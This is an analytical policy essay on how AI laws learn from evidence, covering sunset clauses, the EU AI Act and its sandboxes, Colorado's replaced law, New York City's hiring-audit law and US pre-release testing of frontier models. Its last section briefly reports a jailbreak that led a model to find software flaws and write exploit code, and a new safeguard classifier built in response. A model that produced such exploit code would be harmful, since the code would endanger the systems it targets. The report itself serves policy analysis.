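Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, want any AI statute to carry a sunset clause, a sunrise clause and a scheduled review that names who will judge the law and by what measures. They argue that an expiring rule "must earn renewal with evidence". One of their examples is a law that uses computing power to decide which models it covers, because a threshold meant for the largest few models soon covers many more. Section 702 and the cybersecurity law suggest that their claim about evidence is too hopeful. Renewal depends on votes, and evidence helps only if somebody has gathered it and the people voting care about it.

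Frazier accepts much of this in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*. Vague criteria and weak evaluators leave companies guessing whether a law will last, and supporters sometimes promise a faithful review to win votes and then make the law permanent. Frazier suggests that the growing number of university centres on AI law could evaluate the laws. They would be cheaper than a Texas-style commission and less exposed to pressure from legislators, but they could not make a legislature read their work, and some might take money from AI companies.

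Past reviews of federal regulations have led to very different amounts of change. According to Frazier, nine agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very little, while a 2014 study of 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of cases. The 90% figure may overstate how much the agencies changed, because it includes clarifications, which can be minor.

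The case for sunrise clauses is simpler. California's privacy agency missed the deadlines for writing its own rules, and a court delayed enforcement. A sunrise clause would have held the duties back until the agency had hired enough staff. Dickinson and Frazier would likewise wait until an agency can judge the safety documents that AI companies send it, since otherwise the law only creates the appearance of oversight. A sunrise clause directly remedies this problem of premature load bearing, which Pritchett and colleagues saw in overloaded ministries.

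Legislators who dislike a law can also use a staffing condition to block it quietly. If the duties begin only when the regulator has twenty qualified staff, they can fund only nineteen. Starting the simplest duties, such as reporting accidents, on a fixed date regardless of staffing would limit the damage.

Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will pass statutes like this, because elections reward visible action more than patient revision. They would rather have courts apply existing law on defects and negligence, and they think doing nothing may be the best option. Anyone who agrees has less reason to worry if a useful rule lapses by accident.

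### Does expiry favour the regulated company?

One argument against putting a sunset clause in an AI safety law is that the law would eventually lapse. A company that dislikes the law would need only one committee chairman to block renewal, and it could try again at every expiry date. The people the law protects would find it harder to campaign for renewal, because they are numerous and unorganised and each has little at stake.

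The argument is right about rules that restrict companies. Gersen's point that lobbyists must return and can be punished for misleading legislators helps a little, but only if legislators find out they were misled. A temporary law may also be the only kind that can pass, and three years of a rule may be better than none.

But the cybersecurity law shows that expiry can also work against industry, because it disadvantages whoever needs the law to continue. When a law gives companies a benefit, such as a waiver or protection from lawsuits, expiry makes them justify it again, so legislators can use short terms fairly freely. When a law imposes a duty on companies, it is usually safer to schedule a review that leaves the duty in force until legislators vote to change it.

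Legislators can also choose which rule applies after a law expires. In the imaginary state, the clinic law expires after three years and leaves clinics with no duty to review AI drafts, which would suit the software vendors. If the original rule returned instead, and a nurse had to read every draft, the vendors would want a renewal and would have a reason to bring legislators the error counts that might justify lighter checks. The fallback rule shouldn't be so strict that the software becomes unusable, because opponents of AI could then ban it by blocking the renewal vote.

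## The EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force in August 2024, has no sunset clause. Its duties on companies last until legislators change them, so they can't lapse as the US cybersecurity law did. The Act schedules reviews to prompt changes, but nothing changes automatically when a review finds a problem. The Act therefore depends heavily on evidence reaching people willing to amend it.

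In most respects the Act is a blueprint. Legislators settled the whole scheme in advance and gave all 27 member states the same duties on the same dates. The Act bans a few practices, sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sifting job applications. AI that performs a safety function in a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and several other matters. Many providers can carry out this assessment themselves.

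One stated aim of the Act's sandboxes is "evidence-based regulatory learning". *Testbed Europe* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, uses this phrase to argue that the whole Act works as a permanent experiment.

### Where the evidence goes

Most of the evidence comes from companies and passes through a national authority. It may then reach the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), or the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

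| Mechanism | What it produces | Who receives it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National sandboxes (Articles 57 and 58) | An exit report on each product and a yearly report on lessons | National authority, then AI Office and Board | Speed of the product's assessment, guidance, possibly the Act |
| Testing in real conditions (Articles 60 and 61) | Results from use outside the laboratory | Provider, under a plan the authority approves | Mainly the product |
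| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Data on how a system performs after sale | Mainly the provider | Mainly the product |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Accounts of serious harm | National authority | Whether the product stays on sale |
| Technical standards | Detailed tests and procedures | Providers and assessors | What the general duties mean in practice |
| Codes of practice | Agreed methods for labelling AI content and for general-purpose models | AI Office and companies | How companies show that they comply |
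| Delegated acts | No new evidence | Parliament and Council, which can object | Annexes, including the list of high-risk uses |
| Scheduled reviews (Article 112) | Yearly checks of the bans and the high-risk list, and a full evaluation | Parliament and Council | The Act itself, if legislators agree |

Suppose an imaginary company in Vilnius makes software that ranks job applicants and tests it in a Lithuanian sandbox. The tests show that the software marks people down for gaps in their careers, and nobody can tell whether this breaches the duty on accuracy. That is quite likely to happen, because Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, find no agreed thresholds for many of the properties the Act requires. An engineer asked to assess robustness will look for a benchmark, while a lawyer will think about legal obligations, and neither can easily check the other's answer. To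 change the rule, the finding would have to pass through several steps:

1. The authority writes an exit report on the tests and their results. Assessors must take it into account favourably, but it doesn't certify the product.
2. The authority describes the problem in its yearly report to the AI Office and the Board, and can recommend a change to the Act.
3. The Commission takes the report into account where it thinks this appropriate. It can publish guidance, ask for a better standard, or amend an annex through a delegated act.
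4. If the Act itself needs changing, the Commission proposes an amendment, which Parliament and the Council (the member states' ministers) must pass.

The first step is weak because, under the 2024 text, the Commission and the Board can read an exit report only if the company agrees, and the public can read it only if the company and the authority both agree. A company whose software discriminated would have little reason to agree. Buscemi and colleagues want sandboxes to keep negative results and report evidence in comparable forms. The yearly reports could partly do this by describing failures without naming the company.

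In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar route, in which firms produce evidence, authorities and standards bodies combine it, and the Commission changes the rules. They call the Commission the only body with the legal power to adapt the rules. That is right for delegated acts, but the Commission can only propose changes to the Act itself.

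They also argue that some legal uncertainty is useful, because engineers, lawyers and regulators have to work out together what a vague duty means, and settling its meaning too early would stop them from learning. This is reasonable for a product still in a sandbox, but less attractive for a company that is already selling the product and could be fined for guessing wrong.

Incident reports are probably the most valuable source of evidence, since they don't depend on volunteers. But providers can only report incidents they find out about, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved.

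### Standards and codes

A company can meet the Act's general duties by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Regulators then presume that the company's system complies. Standards therefore determine much of what the Act requires, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) quotes the view that this is "where the real rule-making" will happen.

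Industry leads the standards work, so companies have much influence over the details of their own duties. Critics cited by Ahern also doubt that a technical standard can deal properly with fundamental rights. A company could meet a standard's numerical requirement while its software still treated people unfairly.

Codes of practice are easier to revise than the Act because changing one doesn't require a new law. Following a code doesn't create the presumption of compliance that following a standard does, but developers of general-purpose models can rely on a code to show compliance if it has been officially assessed as adequate.

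### Spain's early start

Article 57 originally required every member state to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026. Ahern checked public plans in June 2025.

| Stage in June 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Running | Spain |
| Actively preparing | Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
| Plans announced | Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
| No detailed public plan | 16 countries, including France, Germany and Italy |

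Greece doesn't appear in any of the groups. Ahern suggests that experience with financial sandboxes helped, and her lists provide weak evidence for that. Eight of the ten countries in the first three groups had run one, compared with eight of the sixteen in the last group. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in eight.

The count is old, and there seems to be no newer one. Finland expected to have its sandbox rules in force by February 2026, so Spain may no longer be alone. But in July 2026 legislators moved the deadline back a year, and in September the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog described much of the Act's machinery as designed but not yet operational.

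Spain opened its first call for applications in late December 2024 and began testing on 3 April 2025. It accepted 12 of 44 applications (27%), close to the share that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority accepted in its early rounds. The degree of innovation counted for 20% of an applicant's score. The selected systems included a credit-risk tool, two hiring or job-matching tools, facial recognition, software for transcribing emergency calls, and a warning system for incidents in crowds.

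Spain picked a wide range of systems so that regulators would learn about many sectors. The pilot can show which requirements are hard to apply, but with only one or two systems of each kind, it can't show how often hiring software discriminates. Spain planned to publish the technical guides written in the sandbox and a report on best practice, which would help companies that weren't selected. The British financial sandbox mostly doesn't help such companies. Spain's report would be even more informative if it listed the requirements that participants could not meet or understand.

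### Staff, coordination and reasons to join

A sandbox team for the AI Act needs people who understand software, product safety and fundamental rights. It must also work with the regulators for data protection, equality, consumer protection and competition, who keep their own powers over participants. Ahern expects this to be expensive because financial sandboxes, which deal with a narrower set of risks, already take a lot of staff time.

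*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) divides a company's participation in a sandbox into 29 activities, from advice before it applies to monitoring after it leaves. The paper distinguishes a core sandbox, in which the regulator gives legal guidance, from an extended one, in which technical experts also test the system. A country short of engineers may well offer only the core sandbox, and would then learn what confuses companies but little about how their products behave.

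Coordination between countries is a separate problem. The Commission was supposed to set detailed common rules, but in 2025 countries were designing their sandboxes without them. If one country interprets the Act more leniently than its neighbours, companies can apply to its sandbox. Ahern warns that a sandbox might attract companies because it has a reputation for being captured by industry. Governments that advertise their sandboxes to AI start-ups have some reason to allow this.

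Companies may also stay away. A participant gets free advice from the regulator, and the regulator can't fine it under the AI Act if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Against that, Ahern lists several reasons for reluctance:

- The sandbox can't certify that the product complies.
- Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply in full.
- The company may have to show trade secrets to officials who also deal with its competitors.
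- Regulators may discover problems and suspend the tests.
- People harmed during a test can still sue.

It isn't clear how far a sandbox relaxes the Act's rules. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues think an authority may sometimes let a participant put off duties such as documentation. Ahern thinks the duties still apply and the sandbox removes only the fines. A company's lawyer would want that settled before advising the company to join.

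Instead of joining a sandbox, large companies can pay for private testing, follow the standards once these exist, or run their own tests in real conditions under Article 60. Ahern reports anecdotal evidence from advisers suggesting that many would rather rely on lawyers than on a sandbox. If so, most sandbox participants will be small companies, and regulators will learn least about the systems that affect the most people. Spain's approach of choosing participants for variety can't fix this if large providers don't apply.

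Ahern suggests requiring participants to insure against harm to others, as Britain did for automated vehicles. That would protect the public better than exempting participants from lawsuits, though it would add to the cost of joining.

### The Digital Omnibus

According to Agent Liability EU (2026), the Commission presented a package of amendments to the Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. The high-risk duties for Annex III were due to start in August 2026, so legislators had less than nine months to consider the amendments before then.

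The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted its amendments in March. Mondaq (2026) reports that negotiators expected a deal with the Council in late April, but a dispute over Annex I delayed it. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June and the Council did so on 29 June. The text took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

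The dates below come from the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), with two exceptions. The start date of the new bans comes from Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and the sandbox deadline comes from *Testbed Europe*.

| Rule | Old start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
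| A sandbox in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI for making intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus also changed the Act's learning mechanisms by allowing the AI Office to run its own sandbox and letting companies test more kinds of products in real conditions. Both changes should produce more evidence.

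The Omnibus also dropped the 2024 Act's requirement that the Commission write a binding template for post-market monitoring plans. The Commission is instead due to issue guidance and a voluntary template by September 2027, so that each provider can fit monitoring to its own organisation. This is easier for providers, but it will make the evidence harder to use. Two companies selling hiring software, for example, could track different errors in different ways, leaving a regulator unable to tell which product was worse.

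A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling that type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, even ones that would make the system safer. AI products change so often that many will probably lose the exemption fairly soon.

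### Learning or running late?

On a favourable reading, the EU did what adaptive regulation recommends. Officials saw that the standards were late, that many national authorities weren't ready, and that compliance was costing more than expected, so they changed the timetable before the duties began. Keeping the original dates would have placed duties on authorities that barely existed, which is premature load bearing, and left companies to guess what the law required. On this view, legislators used the experience of setting up the Act as evidence and acted on it in about eight months, which is quick for a law of this size.

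The less favourable reading is that the EU missed its own deadlines and moved them. The legislators' stated reasons for the postponement concern standards, guidance and authorities, not the effects of the high-risk duties on job applicants or patients. Those duties had not started, so nobody could have measured whether they reduced wrongful rejections.

The second reading fits the high-risk duties better. Delaying them may still have been sensible, since regulators would have learned little from enforcing rules that nobody could interpret. But the delay was a response to the state's lack of preparation, and it would have been needed however well the rules worked.

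Other parts of the Omnibus look more like adaptation. Apps that create fake nude pictures of real people spread after the Act passed, and legislators added a ban. The change to the duty on AI literacy is a more doubtful case. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support this. Legislators cited experience shared by stakeholders and data on the burden for small companies. Much of this evidence about the burden presumably came from those who bore it, and the published reasons don't mention any measurement of what staff had learned. The literacy duty was already in force when the Omnibus weakened it, although the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* states that the Omnibus rolled back nothing in force.

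The Commission's original proposal came closer to a sunrise clause. The high-risk duties would have started once the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on the dates in the table at the latest. Legislators kept only the fixed dates. A conditional start would have tied the duties to readiness, but it would also have given companies a reason to delay the standards their own experts help to write. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but the duties could start in December 2027 with the standards unfinished unless legislators postpone the duties again.

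Under the 2024 dates, sandboxes and Annex III duties were due on the same day. Under the new timetable, the sandboxes are due four months before the duties, but the British financial sandbox takes roughly a year from application to final report. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have no results when the duties begin.

The delay also means the Act's reviews will have less experience to draw on. The 2024 text schedules the first full evaluation for August 2029. If that date holds, evaluators will have about twenty months of experience with Annex III instead of three years, and one year with Annex I. AI will also have changed during the sixteen-month postponement, so a standard based on 2025 systems may need revising before anyone has to follow it.

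The postponement may be useful because it gives member states about a year to record how hiring, credit and school admissions software treats people before the duties begin. They could compare those figures with the results in 2028. They could also compare systems launched shortly before the start date, which are temporarily exempt from the duties, with systems launched shortly after, though this comparison would be imperfect because providers choose when to launch.

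### A common approach to sandboxes

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation on regulatory sandboxes of all kinds, alongside a larger bill called the European Innovation Act. A Recommendation isn't binding, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

Member states agreed on the text in early December, as The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports. Under it, they should set clear conditions for taking part, including who is liable, and have procedures for stopping tests that fail or could cause harm. The text also encourages cross-border sandboxes and joint work on evaluating sandboxes, and gives guidance on collecting and analysing results.

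Several of these points address Ahern's complaints about unclear liability and countries taking different approaches. The guidance on results could be the most useful part, because 27 countries running small sandboxes will learn much more if they record the same things. A dozen hiring tools tested in the same way, for example, would begin to show a pattern that one tool in one country's sandbox could not. Member states can ignore the Recommendation, though, and it doesn't remove the AI Act's limits. Under the Recommendation, a sandbox may offer temporary exemptions from specific laws, whereas a participant in an AI Act sandbox remains subject to most of them.

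### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, two years before the EU's high-risk duties were due to start, and drew on similar ideas. The law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it required annual impact assessments. CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a report from a project that tracks state AI bills, describes how legislators tried and failed to amend the law in 2025, then delayed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 in a special session that August.

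In October, Governor Jared Polis set up a work group that included consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and investors. In March 2026 it unanimously proposed replacing Colorado's 2024 law, which the AI company xAI was meanwhile challenging in court. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, and the 2024 law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

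Colorado's new AI law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as those on jobs or housing. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps the duties to inform people and maintain records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

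Colorado's legislators revised their law twice in two years without any experience of how it worked. Nobody knows whether the impact assessments would have found discrimination or become mere paperwork, or how much they would have cost, so supporters and opponents of the original law can both keep the views they held in 2024. The work group's unanimous vote is evidence that its members could accept the new rules, which has some value because a law that everyone resists is hard to enforce. The vote doesn't show that the new rules protect people better than the old ones would have.

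The EU kept its high-risk duties and postponed them, so it may still find out whether they work. Colorado dropped the duties, including the impact assessments, which would have been the law's main source of information. It could have applied the original law to a single field, such as hiring by large employers, for a year before deciding about the rest. Companies in that field would have borne the cost of the trial, but legislators would have had evidence as well as predictions.

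The new law could still produce some evidence. The work group's draft gave people the right to correct wrong data and to ask for a human to review a decision against them. If Colorado recorded how often those reviews reversed the software's decision, it would have a first, rough measure of how often the software was wrong.

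## New York City's audits of hiring software

Colorado dropped its impact assessments before they began, but New York City has tried a narrower version of the same idea. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, makes employers publish yearly bias audits of software that helps them choose among job applicants. It was the first law in the world to require this, and it has been in force long enough to test for isomorphic mimicry, in which a rule looks like an effective one but doesn't work like one.

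### What employers must do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out employers' duties. An employer may use a hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualities the tool assesses.

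The vendor that built the software has no duties under the law, and auditors don't need the city's approval. An employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups doesn't have to do anything about it, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. A different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles complaints of discrimination.

The law covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a person's conclusion. An employer that treats the output as one of several equal factors is not covered. Two companies could therefore use the same software on similar applicants, and only one would need an audit.

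### Working out an impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which divides the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. In one of the final rule's examples, a tool screens résumés and picks 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants:

- White applicants: 412 ÷ 797 = 51.7%
- Black applicants: 170 ÷ 390 = 43.6%
- Impact ratio for Black applicants: 43.6 ÷ 51.7 = 0.84

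Federal agencies that enforce discrimination law treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but most readers would consider 0.84 a passing result.

The example leaves out another 250 people whose sex or race the employer didn't know. The audit must state how many there were, but it doesn't have to state how the tool treated them. If just 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall below 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated the widest possible range for the ratio by assuming that everyone missing belonged to one group, which in this example gives 0.51 to 1.27. That assumption is unrealistic, as they acknowledge, but 83% of the 116 audits they found lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

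Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, the only ratio below 0.8 when sex and race are combined is 0.79, for Native American women, who are 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit it. The rule has a statistical reason, since selecting one more of the 17 would have raised the ratio to 0.90, but it means the smallest groups often go unexamined.

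For tools that score candidates without selecting anyone, the audit counts how many people in each group score above the median. A tool could put women in the top half as often as men but rarely in the top tenth, and the audit would not show this disparity even if an employer interviewed only the top tenth. The audit does not cover age or disability.

When an employer has too little real data, its auditor may use test data, for which DCWP sets no standards. About 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data, and in some cases the auditor had made up the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will show little bias in a large enough sample, even if the tool is biased against real applicants.

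### What 155 students could find

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in late 2023 and searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. The employers were a random sample, drawn mostly from those that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites, and recorded anything that might be an audit or notice. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask for corrections.

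The students found 18 audits (5% of employers) and 13 notices (3%). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, they found 14 audits and 12 notices. They didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices sent by email. The sample also leans towards professional work.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such software, may have decided the law doesn't cover how it uses it, or may never have heard of the law. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or have chosen not to publish it. Outsiders can't tell which of these applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Nobody knows how many employers use a covered tool, so the compliance rate can't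 be calculated.

The audits that employers did publish were surprisingly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. A companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. Some said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

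Employers have a reason to hide bad audit results. A violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500 in fines, but an employer that saw a 1% chance of being caught would expect to lose only about $5,500. Publishing a low impact ratio would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue for discrimination. Still, employers don't hide every bad result. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year longer and found that 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8.

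### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the agency's procedures, made test calls to 311 (the city's general helpline), and rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, carries out audits under the law and would probably gain from stricter enforcement.

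DCWP found one problem among the 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they used. These are not proven violations, but differences of judgment alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. DCWP's reviewers did not use its formal enforcement workbook or consult engineers in the city's technology office, though both were available to them.

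DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of employers with audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published. It was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified waiting for complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions, staff training, better tracking of complaints, and more use of the technology office. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a way to find violations without them, or fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had identified. Those steps would have shown whether non-compliance was widespread. Some evidence of non-compliance was already public. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the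 employer began using the tool, which the rule requires.

### What changed in 2026

Sam Levine became commissioner of DCWP in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

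In February, DCWP inspected employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 registered ones (DCWP, 2026). It could not do the same for employers that use hiring software, because it has no list of them.

The law on hiring software has not changed. As of August, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still had the 2023 rule and a complaint form but no register of audits. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a single study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. State bills would also cover tools that only support a human decision and would let applicants sue employers and vendors, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. For now, Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes, stricter enforcement depends on whether DCWP carries out the Comptroller's recommendations.

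### Where the feedback loop broke

Evidence about the law is supposed to come first from job applicants who notice a problem. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but applicants who received no notice won't know either. Employers that ignore the law completely are therefore the least likely to attract complaints. Until at least 2025, a complaint made by phone would probably have gone to the wrong place. If a complaint did reach DCWP, the reviewer might have missed most of the problems.

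The published audits could have been a second source of evidence, but the city government doesn't collect them. Without a register, DCWP can't easily see whether ratios are improving or which employers have skipped a year. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023, but found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of them. The other employers may have stopped using the tools, or the researchers may have missed their reports. DCWP could have found out by asking the employers.

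DCWP has the authority to act on such evidence, since it wrote the narrow definition and could rewrite it. But neither the law nor the rule sets a date for doing so. Before the final rule, DCWP revised its proposals twice in less than seven months, in response to comments from employers, software developers, law firms and advocacy groups. It stopped revising once the rule was in force and had begun to produce evidence.

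### Mimicry and its rivals

Low coverage could explain much of the silence. If few employers let software dominate their decisions, few need an audit, and DCWP has little to find. Some employers also stopped using the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it did not use them for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others avoiding them even without enforcement. The law therefore had an effect, but it is unclear whether this helped applicants, because the audits don't compare the software with the people who would otherwise read the applications.

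But low coverage doesn't explain the 17 potential problems at companies that had published audits, or why some clients hid theirs. DCWP could measure coverage by visiting a random sample of large employers that have posted nothing. If it visited 60 and none used a covered tool, the share of such employers using one would probably be below 5%, and the agency's claim that non-compliance is rare would look much stronger.

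The second rival explanation is that the law was deliberately weakened. Gerchick and colleagues cite Groves and colleagues' finding that industry lobbying shaped the definition and helped keep disability and age out of the audits. DCWP said it had changed the definition in December 2022 "to ensure greater focus". The final version added the 2% exclusion, but it also widened the range of techniques that count as AI and required auditors to report how many people they had left out. The record shows who lobbied and what changed, but not whether officials meant the law to be weak. Lobbying over the definition also can't explain why the helpline sent callers to the wrong agency.

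Mimicry best fits the city's enforcement. The city had a complaint line, a workbook and a review of 32 companies, and all three failed when somebody tested them or looked at how officials used them. The African finance reforms had a similar gap between rules and practice. A staff shortage could also have caused these failures, and the larger budget in 2026 will help show which explanation is right. If the reviews stay as weak with more staff, the shortage was not the main problem.

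These explanations can all be partly true. The narrow definition meant that the law covered less than its supporters wanted, though nobody knows how much less, and the city then did little to enforce it.

### Signs that an AI rule works

An outsider can check most of the following without access to a company's software.

| What to check | If the rule works | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Does the regulator know whom it regulates? | It keeps a register or estimates the number from random visits | It does neither |
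| Do test complaints reach the regulator? | Nearly all of them | About one call in four |
| Does a second reviewer agree with the first? | Both find similar numbers of problems | One problem against at least 17 |
| Do published results match what auditors say privately? | Bad results appear about as often in both | Nine of 386 early ratios were below 0.8, but auditors described many more |
| Does a bad result have consequences? | The company fixes or drops the tool | The law requires nothing, though some employers dropped tools |
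| Has evidence changed the rule? | The regulator publishes a revision and its reasons | Not by August 2026 |

A rule could pass every check without helping the people it is meant to protect. New York would also need to know whether applicants from different groups are treated more fairly than before, and it has no figures from before 2023 for comparison. The checks are useful mainly for catching failure early, since a complaint line that loses three calls in four can't be helping many applicants.

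The table omits training sessions and written procedures because an agency can have both without changing anything. Several of DCWP's promises are for training or written procedures, and its reviewers had already ignored one workbook. The Comptroller's staff could find out whether the promises made a difference by calling 311 again and asking DCWP to repeat its review of the same 32 companies.

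## US testing of frontier models before release

New York can still fix its hiring law after three disappointing years because a biased hiring tool harms applicants a few at a time. If a frontier model helped an attacker shut down a power grid, regulators would have much less opportunity to revise their approach. In the summer of 2026, the US government began deciding who could use the strongest models and when, developing the rules as it went.

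### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a striking ability to find and exploit flaws in software. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several departments 60 days to build two things.

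The first was a classified set of tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The second was a voluntary framework, under which a developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help the government choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the first outsiders get the model, which may be well before public release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the legal scholar Heath (2026) objected that the order rested on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

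On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

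The department's letter did not explain the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause was a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable took nothing from attackers that they could not get from other models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it by running the same prompts on other models.

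Over the next 18 days Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and blocks risky ones. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

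Meanwhile OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government approved each of the roughly 20 launch partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this arrangement becoming "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

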